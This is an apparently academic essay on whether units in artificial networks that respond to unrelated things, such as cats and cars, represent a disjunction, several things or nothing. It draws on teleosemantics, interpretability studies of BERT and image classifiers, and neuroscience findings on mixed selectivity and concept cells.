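Training might play the part for units in an artificial network that natural selection plays for organisms. Training lowers the loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. At each step, an algorithm calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, then moves all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces it. A unit's response to whiskers, for example, might survive and grow stronger because it helps later layers produce the label "cat". On this view, the function of a response is whatever it did that lowered the loss and so led training to keep it.

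The 2024 version of *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* defends a view of this kind for language models, but notes that training differs from evolution. Mutations are random, while training moves the weights directly towards lower loss. There is also usually only one network, with no rivals that die out. These differences would matter if only competition between random variants could create functions, but many teleological theorists accept functions that come from individual learning. In both learning and training, a response exists because of what responses like it achieved, so the lack of randomness seems a fairly weak reason to deny that training creates functions.

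A harder problem is saying what a response did to lower the loss. The fur unit that also responded to a photograph of a spoon raises the same problem as the frog. Responding to the texture presumably lowered the loss because the texture usually came with dogs. Neander's account implies that the unit represents the texture, while Millikan's implies that it represents dogs or their fur.

Goldstein and Levinstein observe that the first phase of training a language model rewards good predictions of text but does not directly reward representing the world. They argue that models come to represent the world anyway, as a means of predicting text. But a response that helps predict the word "horse" might represent horses or only the word, and the loss is the same in both cases.

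Others doubt that selection alone can fix what a state represents. According to *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026), teleosemantics assumes that something downstream already uses the state in an organised way, because selection can fix the state's content only if it has such a use. At the start of a network's training, later layers have random weights, so they respond to a unit's activity but do not use it in an organised way. Training then shapes the unit and the later layers together. The unit can still acquire a function, but it is hard to say when that function began.

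Historical theories also imply that if an exact copy of a trained network arose by chance, it would represent nothing, at least at first. Donald Davidson imagined a human version, a molecule-for-molecule double of himself that forms by accident in a swamp. *The Concept of Representation in ML* suggests that such a copy could acquire content once it started to learn from feedback and its successes became stable. This makes its lack of a past less important, though its states would still have no content before that point.

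Finally, training can leave behind responses that never lowered the loss. Some chance connections from the random starting weights may survive because they do little harm. Such a response would resemble the heart's thumping, which is not the heart's function. Researchers can investigate this more easily in a network than in an animal because they can save copies of the network during training and check whether a response lowered the loss as it developed.

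### When no response is a mistake

All of these theories rule out the cow because of some defect in it as a cause. It sets off the state only in bad light, or it was not part of learning, or its effect depends on the effect of horses, or it did not contribute to success. None of these defects seem to apply to cats or cars as causes of the cat-and-car unit's response. Both excite the unit in ordinary, clear photographs, and both are common in the training data. The response to cars seems unlikely to depend on the response to cats, since Olah and colleagues found no resemblance between them that could explain it. If the connections that carry information about whiskers and fur disappeared, shiny car fronts would presumably still excite the unit.

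The two cases also differ in their consequences. Someone who mistakes a cow for a horse may try to saddle it, but an image classifier doesn't normally label a car as a cat just because unit 55 is active, since later layers also receive information from other units. If unit 55's response to cars also helped to lower the loss, cars have as good a claim as cats to be part of its content. Fodor thought that "horse or cow on a dark night" was obviously the wrong answer and that a good theory had to avoid it. "Cat or car" is not obviously wrong for unit 55, so a theory that always ruled out such contents might be wrong.

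## Does a neuron that responds to unrelated things represent a disjunction, several things or nothing?

If responding to cars is not a mistake for unit 55, its activity could still be interpreted in three ways. It could mean "cat or car", so that an image of either would make it correct. It could be ambiguous, meaning "cat" on some occasions and "car" on others, as "bank" has two senses. Or it could mean nothing by itself and only be part of something that has meaning, as the letter c is part of the words "cat" and "car". Unit 55's network has far too many connections to follow by hand, so these interpretations are easier to compare in an invented layer of two units.

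### Three properties in two units

Suppose an image can show a car, a fish or a cat. A car raises the activation of unit 1 by 1, a fish raises that of unit 2 by 1, and a cat raises both by 1. If n₁ and n₂ are the two activations, three units in the next layer compute ReLU(n₁ + n₂ − 1) for cats, ReLU(n₁ − n₂) for cars and ReLU(n₂ − n₁) for fish.

| Image shows | n₁ | n₂ | Cat unit | Car unit | Fish unit |
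|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none of them | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a car | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| a fish | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| a cat | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Units 1 and 2 are both polysemantic, since unit 1 responds to cars and cats and unit 2 to fish and cats. The next layer still identifies each property correctly when it occurs alone. A linear decoder could not do this. The vector for a cat is the sum of the vectors for a car and a fish, so any weighted sum that gives 0 for a car and 0 for a fish also gives 0 for a cat. The cat unit avoids this problem by subtracting 1 from its weighted sum and replacing negative results with zero.

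### The case for each answer

The disjunctive answer explains every step in the next layer. Unit 1 is active exactly when the image shows a cat or a car, and unit 2 exactly when it shows a cat or a fish. If unit 1 is active and unit 2 is not, the image must show a car and neither animal, which is when the car unit is active. If both are active, the image must show either a cat or both a car and a fish. The cat unit ignores the second possibility, so the disjunctive answer shows where the network could go wrong. It also allows unit 1 to be mistaken, as it would be if a shadow activated it in an image with no cat or car.

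An image with both a cat and a car gives unit 1 an activation of 2, which a plain "or" doesn't capture. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) instead describes each neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as 2.78 times "snowmobile" plus 2.60 times "ski" and so on. Unit 1 would be 1 times "cat" plus 1 times "car". This describes more accurately what excites the unit, but it doesn't settle what the unit represents, since the unit may respond to some things by mistake.

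The case for ambiguity is that unit 1's effects depend on unit 2. When unit 2 is inactive, raising n₁ from 0 to 1 turns on the car unit and does nothing to the cat unit. When unit 2 is active, the same change turns on the cat unit and turns off the fish unit. Unit 2 seems to determine the sense of unit 1, as the rest of a sentence determines the sense of "bank".

The comparison is imperfect, though, because in "the bank of the river" the meaning of "river" does not depend on "bank", whereas unit 2 is just as ambiguous as unit 1 and its sense depends on unit 1. Saying that each unit means "cat" when both are active also raises a problem. The layer would then represent the cat twice, and one representation should be enough to activate the cat unit, but that unit stays at 0 unless both units are active.

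The third answer, that unit 1 means nothing by itself, fits the fact that no unit in the next layer uses unit 1 alone. The letter c appears in "cat" and "car" but not in "fish", so someone choosing among these three words could rule out "fish" on seeing a c. But nobody thinks that c means "cat or car". So the perfect correlation between unit 1 and "cat or car" does not show that unit 1 means "cat or car".

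Theories of how networks learn give some reason to expect units to be like letters, each of which appears in many words. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, points out that training determines the feature directions but not the axes. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) treats a feature as a code spread over a set of neurons, with one neuron belonging to several codes. Its trained networks learned overlapping codes even when they had fewer features than neurons. The suggested reason is that there are many more ways to do a computation with overlapping codes than with separate ones, so training is more likely to find an overlapping one. If so, letter-like units may be normal even in layers with enough neurons to give each feature its own.

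If unit 1 is only part of a vehicle, it is not obvious what the whole vehicle is. The direction (1, 1) alone is not enough. A faint cat might produce (0.5, 0.5), which has the same direction, but the cat unit would compute ReLU(0) and stay off. Real networks behave similarly. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* reports that multiplying all the activations in one layer of an image classifier by the same factor, which keeps their direction the same, can change the class that the network assigns, in one case from cougar to cheetah. A direction therefore seems to have its content only within some range of lengths.

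### What theories of content imply about unit 1

Williams and colleagues ask whether a vector's content depends on its relations to inputs, outputs, training examples or other vehicles. For unit 1, theories based on different relations support different answers about what it represents.

Suppose cars, fish and cats are equally common and never appear together. When unit 1 is active, the probability that the image shows a cat is one half, and the probability that it shows a cat or a car is 1. On Dretske's original theory, unit 1 therefore carries the information that there is a cat or a car, which supports the disjunctive answer. The two units together carry more specific information, because the probability of a cat is 1 when both are active.

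Fodor's theory is also causal, but it gives a different answer. One could remove the connections through which cars excite unit 1 without affecting its response to cats, or the reverse. Neither response depends on the other, so neither "cat" nor "car" passes his test. The word "bank" would also fail, because riversides and financial institutions independently lead people to use it. If the theory allows one basic law for each sense of an ambiguous word, as it presumably must, unit 1 is ambiguous too.

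Theories based on selection also tend to support several contents. Training kept the response to cats because it helped the cat unit, and the response to cars because it helped the car unit. A tongue has two functions, tasting food and moving it around the mouth, and we don't merge these into a single function of tasting or moving. Unit 1 similarly has two functions, each with its own conditions for success.

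This assumes that both responses lowered the loss. If the response to cars were instead one of the chance collisions that *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* describes, and nothing used it, unit 1 would mean "cat" and its responses to cars would be errors. A neuron can therefore respond to unrelated things and represent only one of them.

On Millikan's theory, a representation's content depends on the systems that use it, and the car, cat and fish units all use unit 1. When unit 1 is active, the car unit does its job if there is a car, and the cat unit if there is a cat. A higher n₁ lowers the fish unit's activation, which helps when the image shows something other than a fish. Counting each user separately gives unit 1 the contents "car", "cat" and "not a fish". But all three users depend on n₁ and n₂ together. If a vehicle is whatever its users respond to, the pair is the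 vehicle and unit 1 is only part of it.

Shea's account is compatible with more than one answer. The network sorts images successfully because (1, 0) correlates with cars, (0, 1) with fish and (1, 1) with cats, which suggests that the patterns have content. A more detailed explanation is that unit 1 correlates with "cat or car", unit 2 correlates with "cat or fish", and the next layer combines the two, which suggests that the units have disjunctive contents. Both explanations are true, so the answer depends on how much detail the theory requires. The ambiguous reading seems the weakest of the three here, since neither explanation needs it.

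### A car and a fish together

Now suppose that an image shows a car and a fish. Their vectors add up to (1, 1). The cat unit has an activation of 1 and the other two units have 0, so the network detects a cat but neither the car nor the fish. No decoder could distinguish this image from one of a cat using only these two units, because their activations are the same in both cases.

If the pattern (1, 1) means "cat", producing it for a car with fish is an error. If it means "cat, or car with fish", the pattern is correct, and the network goes wrong only in the next layer. Assigning content to the whole pattern avoided the question of what unit 1 means, but the disjunction problem arises again for the pattern.

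Fodor's theory doesn't count the van as an error. A cow sets off HORSE only because horses do, but cars and fish produce (1, 1) through their own connections and would still produce it if cats stopped affecting the layer. The cat unit presumably acquired its weights because cats produced (1, 1) during training, so there is a dependence in the network's history, but Fodor requires the dependence to hold at a single time.

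A natural reply is that the van is an error because cars and fish rarely appear together in training. Suppose that cats, cars and fish each appear in 5% of images, independently of one another. A cat alone produces (1, 1), and so does a car with a fish but no cat, while a cat with a car produces (2, 1). Of the images that produce (1, 1), 95% show a cat and 5% show a car with a fish, just like the horses and cows that set off HORSE. In general, if each thing appears with probability p, the share of these images that show a car with a fish is p.

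But rarity alone cannot make something an error, because the wider content still fits more of the cases, as it did for HORSE. If p rose gradually to 30% or 50%, there would be no particular point at which the errors became part of the content. A unit's content also often includes rare things. A unit that detects mammals still responds correctly to a platypus, even if only one training image in ten thousand shows one.

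The response to the platypus helps the network give the right label, but the response to the van leads to the label "cat" and raises the loss. Training doesn't remove this response because the van is rare and two units have to serve three properties. On Millikan's or Shea's theory, the pattern means "cat" because the occasions when there was a cat explain why the pattern exists, and the response to the van is an error.

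This works best if some cars with fish appeared in training and raised the loss. If none did, there were no failures, and both contents fit every success. A supporter of these theories can say that cars with fish don't belong in the content because they contributed nothing to the successes, but cats in hats may not have contributed anything either, and they are still cats. The difference is the label each image would have received. So the content seems to depend partly on the rule for labelling images, and not only on the images the network saw. This rule is fairly clear for a classifier, but someone who uses this reply for a network that learns without labels would have to say what takes its place.

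Such coincidences are less frequent in larger layers. Superposition depends on having far fewer active features than neurons, as Ivanitskiy and colleagues note, and two units are too few for this. An example in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* also uses too few neurons. Neuron A responds to cat ears, car wheels and clock faces, and neuron B responds to dog noses, dumbbells and car wheels. When both are active, they can turn on a car unit while the units for their other meanings stay below threshold. But a cat's ear next to a dog's nose would also activate both neurons, and photographs of cats with dogs are common.

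Now suppose that each property activates three units and no two properties share more than one. At least three other properties would then have to appear together to imitate one. If each appears independently in 5% of images, a given three appear together in one image in 8,000, compared with one in 400 for a given pair. The risk of imitation is smallest for features that exclude each other, such as two-word phrases, since a language model can store many of them on shared neurons without ever meeting a combination that imitates another feature.

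### When later layers treat the causes alike

Disjunctive content is much more plausible if nothing later in the network distinguishes between the causes. Suppose the two-unit layer belongs to a self-driving car, and a fourth unit in the next layer computes ReLU(n₁) and operates the brakes. This unit brakes for both cats and cars, and braking is right in both cases. For this unit, unit 1 is a complete representational vehicle. Unit 1's content could be "cat or car", much as "aunt" applies to a mother's sister and to a father's sister without being ambiguous. The cat, car and fish units would still work as before, so unit 1 could be a representational vehicle for one later unit and part of one for the others.

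The content might also be something more general, such as "obstacle". The difference matters when the unit is inactive. If a fallen tree does not activate unit 1, the unit has made a mistake if it means "obstacle" but not if it means "cat or car". The theories based on success seem to favour "obstacle", because stopping for obstacles makes the braking useful, although unit 1 would then be a rather poor detector of them.

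Some real neurons seem to have content that is general in this way. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons in language models that appeared to detect the names of particular kinds of athlete. When they averaged each neuron's activation for every item in the model's vocabulary, they found that most of these neurons responded to anything connected with one sport, though the hockey neuron looked more like a neuron for Canada. Another neuron detected the titles of scientific papers with an accuracy score above 0.95 out of 1, but fewer than half of its activations were on paper titles, and the rest were on section titles. "Title" describes this neuron better than "paper title or section title".

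Gurnee and colleagues point out that if a neuron is active for every instance of a property but also for many other things, it may be highly polysemantic, or the model may represent something more general than the property the researchers were looking for. Measures of how well the neuron's activity matches the property can't separate these two cases. The neuron's effects on later computation are better evidence. Gurnee and colleagues computed these effects for neurons that respond to punctuation at the end of a sentence. The neurons raise the probability that the next word has a capital letter and lower the probability of most lower-case words. But they also raise the probability of a few lower-case words, such as "amazon" and "wordpress", which suggests that they help to produce web addresses too. A neuron like this raises and lowers the probabilities of the same words whichever kind of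 full stop activates it, so "full stop" may describe it better than a list of the places where full stops occur.

### How the apparent meaning depends on the test data

So far we have assumed that we know what excites a unit, but researchers usually infer this from what the strongest examples in a collection of texts or images have in common, and the result depends on the collection. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, a study of a language model that Google released in 2018. They took about 625,000 sentences from four collections and found the ten in each that most strongly activated a given neuron in the final layer. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the question-and-answer site Quora asked what particular songs meant. Those from a set of Wikipedia passages began with a date and described historical events, and those from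 a set of novels described characters taking things out of briefcases, pockets and coats.

Neuron 221 was not unusual. Both annotators found a pattern in the top ten sentences for 20 of the 25 neurons examined, compared with 4 of 29 random sets of ten sentences. They found an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron across the four collections.

The different patterns found for a typical BERT neuron are weak evidence that it has two or three meanings, because directions chosen at random in activation space gave almost the same result, with patterns in 27 cases out of 33. Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this by the arrangement of the sentences in that space, where each collection occupies its own region and sentences on similar topics lie close together. The ten sentences furthest along any direction therefore tend to be neighbours with a shared topic, even if the direction represents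 nothing. The number of patterns also depended on the annotator, with one finding 56 per hundred directions and another 160. The similarity between neurons and random directions may be partly due to the choice of layer, since BERT's final layer has no unit-by-unit nonlinearity that would give single neurons a special role.

Some directions seemed to track something consistently. In any one collection, a common word's frequency rose or fell steadily along a neuron's axis for about a quarter of word-neuron pairs. This held across all four collections for only 1.9% of pairs, but that is still much more than chance would produce.

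Unit 1 could create a similar illusion without any change in the network. It would look like a cat detector on a collection of pet photographs and like a car detector on street photographs, and both labels would be partly right. But a neuron whose label changes does not always respond to both things. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) used a method that gives each neuron the label whose human-marked image regions best match the parts of images that activate it. With two different collections of labelled images, 69 of 123 neurons received very different labels. Only 7 of the 69 responded strongly to both of their assigned concepts, so polysemanticity was not the main cause.

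The images within a collection can also hide what a neuron responds to. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) points out that if every plane in the collection is in the sky, it is hard to tell whether a neuron responds to planes or only to planes in the sky. Rare examples can make a neuron seem more specific than it is. In a sample of 300 million words and word fragments, Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that responds to many unrelated word sequences. In a sample of 10 billion, 16 of its top 20 examples were fragments of German words beginning with "Schönhe". Someone who saw only these would probably think that the neuron had a single, very specific meaning.

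The images that activate a neuron most strongly also account for little of its effect on the network. Oikarinen and Weng set each neuron of ResNet-50, an image classifier, to zero in turn and measured the effect on the network's accuracy and loss for each image. On average, the 15 images out of 50,000 that activated a neuron most accounted for 0.26% of its total effect, and the top 10% accounted for 31%. One neuron responded most strongly to snowmobiles, skis and sleds, but at lower levels it responded to dog-like animals. These may be more related than they look, since ImageNet has a category for dog sleds. A later unit with a high threshold could respond to the snow equipment and ignore the dogs. The strength of the neuron's activity could then help determine which of these it represents in a given image, without information from other neurons, but the experiment does not show whether later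 layers use it that way.

Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, measure how much a neuron's label depends on the sample used to find it. They drew 100 random samples from one collection of images, found the neuron's best label on each, and collected labels, starting with the most frequent, until the set covered at least 95 of the 100 runs. They prove a lower limit on the probability that this set contains the right label, but the proof assumes that one candidate label fits better than all others by some margin.

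Unit 1 does not meet this condition if the list contains "cat" and "car" but not "cat or car". Each label then misses the images the other covers, so the more accurate label is the one that names the more common thing in the sample. If cats and cars are about equally common, the final set will probably contain both labels. That is a useful sign that one label is not enough, but the method would give the same result whether the unit was ambiguous, had a disjunctive content or was only part of a representational vehicle.

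Another approach defines a neuron by its effect on the output. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studies neurons that predict a particular next word, and argues that they may escape the BERT illusion because they should predict the same word in any context. The study also drew its examples from several kinds of text, but it considered only the strongest activations, so it doesn't show what these neurons do when they activate less strongly.

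On a theory based on selection, the training data matters most, because only responses to it could have lowered the loss. Google trained BERT on Wikipedia and on novels and other books. The questions about songs come from Quora, so they would be weak evidence of what neuron 221 means. The dated events and the characters emptying their pockets would remain candidates for its meaning, since both come from the kinds of text BERT was trained on, but ten top sentences of each kind are not enough to show that either response was useful in training.

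## What do brain cells that respond to combinations of things show?

Many brain cells also respond to several unrelated things, a property neuroscientists call mixed selectivity. They have recorded such cells since at least the 1980s. A cell has mixed selectivity if its firing rate changes consistently with two or more independent variables, such as the picture an animal sees and the rule it has to follow.

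Fusi, Miller and Rigotti (2016), in *Why neurons mix*, give a reason to expect such cells in the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that supports planning and rule-following. Training a monkey on one demanding task engages about 40% of randomly sampled prefrontal cells. If each cell could do only one job, the monkey would run out of cells after two or three tasks. This suggests that cells have several jobs, but a cell could still do only one job in each task.

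*Mixed selectivity* (Tye, Miller and colleagues, 2024) classifies cells by whether their responses to different variables add up. A cell with pure selectivity responds to only one variable. A cell with linear mixed selectivity fires at a rate that is a weighted sum of its responses to each variable, so its responses to the variables alone predict its response to them together. If no such sum fits, the selectivity is nonlinear. For example, a cell might stay silent for a picture alone and for a rule alone but fire when the two coincide. A firing threshold is enough to produce this. By these definitions, unit 1 in the invented two-unit layer has linear mixed selectivity, because a cat and a car each add 1 to its activation.

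### What a product adds

Tye and colleagues illustrate the use of nonlinear mixing with a mouse that smells banana or strawberry on another mouse's breath, a sign that this fruit is safe. The mouse then finds one of the two fruits and should eat it only if it matches the smell. Let A be 1 if the breath smelled of strawberry and 0 if it smelled of banana, and let B be 1 if the mouse finds a strawberry and 0 if it finds a banana. The mouse should refuse the fruit when exactly one of A and B is 1, a condition called exclusive-or.

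| A | B | A + B | A × B | A + B − 2AB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose a downstream cell adds up its inputs with fixed weights and fires if the total is above a threshold. If its only inputs are A and B, it can't detect a mismatch between them. To do so, it would have to stay silent when both are 0, so the threshold can't be negative. It would also have to fire for A alone and for B alone, so each weight must be above the threshold. But then their sum is above the threshold too, and the cell also fires when both are 1.

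A cell that computes A × B solves the problem, because the weighted sum A + B − 2AB is 1 for a mismatch and 0 for a match. A cell that computes A + B doesn't help, because no weights on A and B alone solve the problem, and weighting their sum only changes those weights. Giving the cell a weight of 3, for example, is the same as adding 3 to the weights of both A and B.

On a graph with one axis per cell, A and B put the four situations at the corners of a square. A plane can separate these corners into two groups in 14 of the 16 possible ways, all but the mismatch and its opposite. Adding a third cell that responds to A + B only tilts the square, but adding one that responds to A × B lifts one corner to make a tetrahedron, whose corners a plane can separate in all 16 ways. The dimensionality of a population's activity is the number of axes needed to locate all its points, which is two for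 the square and three for the tetrahedron. Estimates based on decoders usually add one for the cells' baseline activity, so the maximum equals the number of situations.

The gap grows quickly as the variables take more values. Fusi and colleagues calculate that if two variables have k values each, pure cells provide at most 2k − 1 dimensions, including the baseline, for k² situations. With ten values each, that is 19 dimensions for 100 situations. Reaching all 100 would require cells that mix the variables nonlinearly and differ from each other in what they mix.

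### Monkeys remembering two objects

The best-known evidence that the brain uses mixing in this way comes from an experiment that Rigotti, Fusi, Miller and others published in 2013. Two monkeys each saw two objects, one after the other, and had to remember the objects and their order. The first was one of four objects and the second was one of the remaining three. After a delay, the monkeys did one of two tasks. In the recognition task, they released a bar if a new sequence matched the one they remembered. In the recall task, they saw three objects on a screen and had to look at the two they remembered in the right order. Four first objects, three second objects and two tasks make 24 conditions.

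A large proportion of the 237 cells analysed in the lateral prefrontal cortex mixed variables nonlinearly. One cell responded mostly when object A or D came second, but only in the recall task and only after object C.

The cells together also carried information that they did not show individually. The researchers added noise to each cell's responses until its average rate was the same in both tasks, while preserving the differences between individual conditions. Early in a trial, a decoder reading all the cells could no longer identify the task the monkey was doing. Its accuracy recovered as the monkey had more objects to remember, because the cells' responses to particular combinations still differed between the tasks.

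To measure dimensionality, the researchers used a decoder that applies a threshold to a weighted sum of the cells' activity. There are 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, ways to sort the 24 conditions into two groups, and they estimated how many the decoder could reproduce. They trained it on some trials and tested it on others, so a sorting that depended on random fluctuations would fail. The dimensionality was the base-2 logarithm of the number of successes. In the delay after the second object, it reached the maximum of 24, while for simulated pure cells with the same amount of noise it was below 8.

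Part of the estimate required more than the 237 recorded cells, so the researchers created new ones by relabelling the objects. One cell's responses to A, B, C and D became another cell's responses to B, D, A and C. The researchers checked that this introduced no artificial dimensions. But relabelling assumes that unrecorded cells mix variables as the recorded ones do and differ only in which objects they prefer, which may make the population more varied than a real one. The figure of 24 is therefore an inference about a population larger than the one recorded. The advantage over pure cells probably depends less on this assumption.

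### What happened when the monkeys made mistakes

The monkeys made enough mistakes for analysis only in the recall task, which has 12 conditions, and only 121 cells had enough error trials. The dimensionality was close to 12 on correct trials and significantly lower on error trials. Yet a decoder could identify both objects as well on error trials as on correct ones. The difference in dimensionality became negligible when the researchers removed the nonlinear part of each cell's response, but remained when they removed the linear part. On error trials, the monkeys' prefrontal cells seem to have kept the information about the objects but lost the combinations.

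*A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* (2023) reports something similar in mice, which had to combine two visual cues to decide whether to turn left or right. In the retrosplenial cortex, one of the areas recorded, the average cell carried 86% less information about the exclusive-or of the cues when the mice turned the wrong way. The mice took about as long on these trials as on correct ones, so the errors were probably not just lapses of attention.

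These results fit the idea that later cells depend on the mixed responses. However, neither experiment altered the mixing to see whether behaviour changed, so something else could have disturbed both the mixing and the behaviour. Rigotti and others suggest that on error trials the cells may have been mixing in signals unrelated to the task.

### Is the mixing random?

Random wiring is a simple way to obtain cells that respond to varied mixtures of inputs. *Discriminating neural ensemble patterns through dendritic computations in randomly connected feedforward networks* (2025) describes a model in which random connections and strong nonlinear effects in dendrites, the branches on which a cell receives its inputs, produce cells selective for mixtures of three or four inputs. If mixing in real brains is random, the particular combination that excites a cell is arbitrary, but if the mixing has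 structure, the combination might indicate what the cell is for.

Kaufman, Benna and colleagues (2022), in *The implications of categorical and category-free mixed selectivity on representational geometries*, call a population categorical if its cells fall into groups with similar responses, and category-free if they don't. Fusi and colleagues cite recordings from the rat parietal cortex that look category-free. Another team found clear clusters in the rat orbitofrontal cortex, but all the task variables could be decoded from every cluster, so no cluster was dedicated to a single variable. Kaufman and colleagues also warn that statistical tests for clusters lose power quickly as the number of variables grows, so failing to find clusters is fairly weak evidence of randomness.

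*Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action* (2024) also reports structure, in more recent recordings from monkeys that judged whether two numbers were the same. Some prefrontal cells responded only to number, only to order or only to the decision, while others responded to combinations of these. The population represented the decision in a few dimensions that did not depend on which numbers the monkey had seen, and a decoder for the decision also worked on new pairs of numbers.

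*Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* (2026) followed two macaques from the first session of learning a task. They saw a colour and then a shape, and the exclusive-or of the two determined whether they would get a reward. Across 376 cells, dimensionality fell as the monkeys learned. The task needs only one particular combination, though an exclusive-or might seem to call for high dimensionality. Tye and colleagues point out that a network trained for a single task may need only a few specific mixtures, while a wide variety is most useful when the population's future task isn't known in advance.

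No brain could mix every variable. Tye and colleagues estimate that separating all 1,048,576 combinations of 20 yes-or-no variables would take about as many cells. If two tasks each used a separate ten of those variables, 2,048 cells would be enough. The team proposes that brain rhythms and chemical signals select which variables the cells mix at a given time. *Evaluating theories of neural information integration during visual search* (2024) sets out other possibilities. Cells might encode intermediate quantities that a decision needs, such as the expected value of an action, or belong to circuits specialised for one computation. A cell that looks like an arbitrary mixture under one of these theories could have a single, sensible content under another.

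### The costs of mixing

Kaufman and colleagues describe two disadvantages of nonlinear mixing, one of which is poorer generalisation. If a cell responds to a high-pitched tone only in one context, a decoder that relies on it to detect high-pitched tones will fail in the other context. With linear mixing, the direction that encodes pitch stays the same across contexts, so a decoder trained in one can work in the other.

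The other drawback is sensitivity to noise. Suppose the activities of the cells computing A, B and A × B vary independently around their correct values, with a standard deviation of 0.2. A readout of A alone, with a threshold of 0.5, is wrong about 0.6% of the time. A readout of A + B − 2AB is wrong about 15% of the time, because it combines the noise of all three cells and doubles the noise of the A × B cell. Using more cells with the same responses would reduce the error but make the cells' responses less varied.

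Johnston, Palmer and Freedman (2020), in *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation*, argue that nonlinear mixing can instead help unreliable cells transmit information reliably. The two claims are compatible because the effect of noise depends on what is being read out. In the same example, the cell for A × B increases the distance between the situation where both are 1 and its nearest neighbours from 1 to about 1.41. A readout that identifies which of the four situations has occurred is then less likely to confuse this one with another.

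### Cells that respond to one person

Some brain cells, now called concept cells, seem to have much simpler content. In 2005, Quian Quiroga and others reported recordings from people with epilepsy whose doctors had implanted electrodes in the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory. One cell responded to many different photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston but not to photographs of other people. Another responded to pictures of Halle Berry, including a drawing, and to her written name. The name looks nothing like the face, so a shared visual feature can't explain the response.

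Concept cells are the best candidates in the brain for single units with determinate content, but they may also be polysemantic. The Aniston cell later responded to Lisa Kudrow, who starred in the same television series. Some of the same researchers estimated that such a cell responds to about half a percent of the things a person can recognise, or 50 to 150 things for someone who recognises 10,000 to 30,000. A session with 100 pictures would on average include fewer than one of these, so it would miss most of what the cell responds to.

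The cells that are easiest to label are not necessarily the only ones that matter. Place cells in the hippocampus, part of the medial temporal lobe, fire when an animal is in a particular location. Kaufman and colleagues report that a decoder can still determine an animal's position after researchers discard all the place cells.

### What a single mixed cell means

Fusi and colleagues conclude that the activity of a single mixed cell "doesn't mean anything by itself", and that only the activity of other cells can determine what information it carries. *Revisiting Persistent Neuronal Activity During Covert Spatial Attention* (2021) claims, more cautiously, that a given firing rate cannot be assigned unambiguously to one state of one function. *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* (Vaccari, Diomedi and colleagues, 2022) says that the idea of a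 single cell encoding a specific stimulus "may become obsolete", but still regards single cells as the components that compute.

The recordings support the cautious claim that when a cell's rate depends on both the object and the task, you often can't identify either from the rate alone. Such a cell can still have a definite content. The cell that computes A × B is active only when the breath and the fruit both smell of strawberry, which is as definite a content as "strawberry". The monkey cell that responded to A or D after C in the recall task is more awkward to describe, but perhaps only because of the variables that the experimenters chose.

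Neuroscientists accept that the classification of a cell depends on which variables are chosen. Tye and colleagues describe a cell that responds to both written and spoken praise. It has linear mixed selectivity if the variables are written praise and spoken praise, and pure selectivity if the variable is praise. Kaufman and colleagues give a similar example of a cell that can be described as mixing the size and probability of a reward, or as responding to the value of an action. A unit that responds to cats and cars raises the same difficulty if "obstacle" is also one of the variables. A cell's selectivity can also change with experience. *Persistent representation of a prior schema in the orbitofrontal cortex* (2026) reports that fewer than 5% of recorded cells in rats distinguished trials by the rule in the first training session, and that more did so as the rats learned the rule.

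The dimensionality of the population's activity depends on how the experimenters group trials into conditions, not on the list of variables. But it doesn't settle what the population represents either. If the activity has all 24 dimensions, a linear decoder can extract any of the 16.8 million sortings of the conditions into two groups, including "A then B in recognition, or D then C in recall". The monkeys presumably had no use for most of these. If a population represented everything a decoder could extract from it, high dimensionality would make its content less determinate.

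A cell's content depends on what later cells do with its activity, or did during learning, and the evidence on this is mostly indirect. Fusi and colleagues assume that if a simple artificial network can read some information from a population, the brain can too. This is a reasonable assumption about what the brain could do, but it doesn't show what later cells actually do. The best evidence on that comes from the error trials, and it is correlational. So the findings support the claim that a mixed cell's firing rate seldom identifies the value of one variable, but not the claim that the cell has no content.

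### Mixed selectivity and superposition

The case for treating the population as the vehicle carries over fairly well to artificial networks. Hacohen and Vishne, in *Neural Representations Without Original Content*, discuss an experiment from 2013 in which Mante and others showed monkeys moving coloured dots and told them on each trial to judge either the motion or the colour. Most of the prefrontal cells mixed variables, but across the population, motion, colour and choice varied along roughly perpendicular directions. These directions are like those for cats and cars in the turned drawing. (Hacohen and Vishne also argue that content then depends partly on the researcher's interests, which is a further step.)

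The parallel with superposition is weaker. Rigotti and others recorded 237 cells and had 24 conditions, so cells were not scarce. Nonlinear mixing in these cells spread a few variables over more dimensions than they needed, which lets a linear readout pick out more combinations of them. Superposition instead fits more features into a layer than the layer has dimensions. The main difficulty for a readout is noise in the monkey's brain and interference in a superposed layer. Superposition also depends on sparsity, which matters much less in the monkey experiment because the delay period of every trial involved a first object, a second object and a task.

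A single artificial layer could both compute new combinations of some properties and pack others into overlapping directions. Finding mixed units in a layer doesn't show which of the two is happening, because a ReLU unit with several inputs will usually mix them nonlinearly. Counting dimensions would help only if researchers also knew how many features the layer carries. In the monkey experiments, researchers chose the objects and the tasks, so they had a list of the variables before recording any cells. Researchers don't have such a list for a trained language model.

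## What did the connectionist debate settle about overlapping representations?

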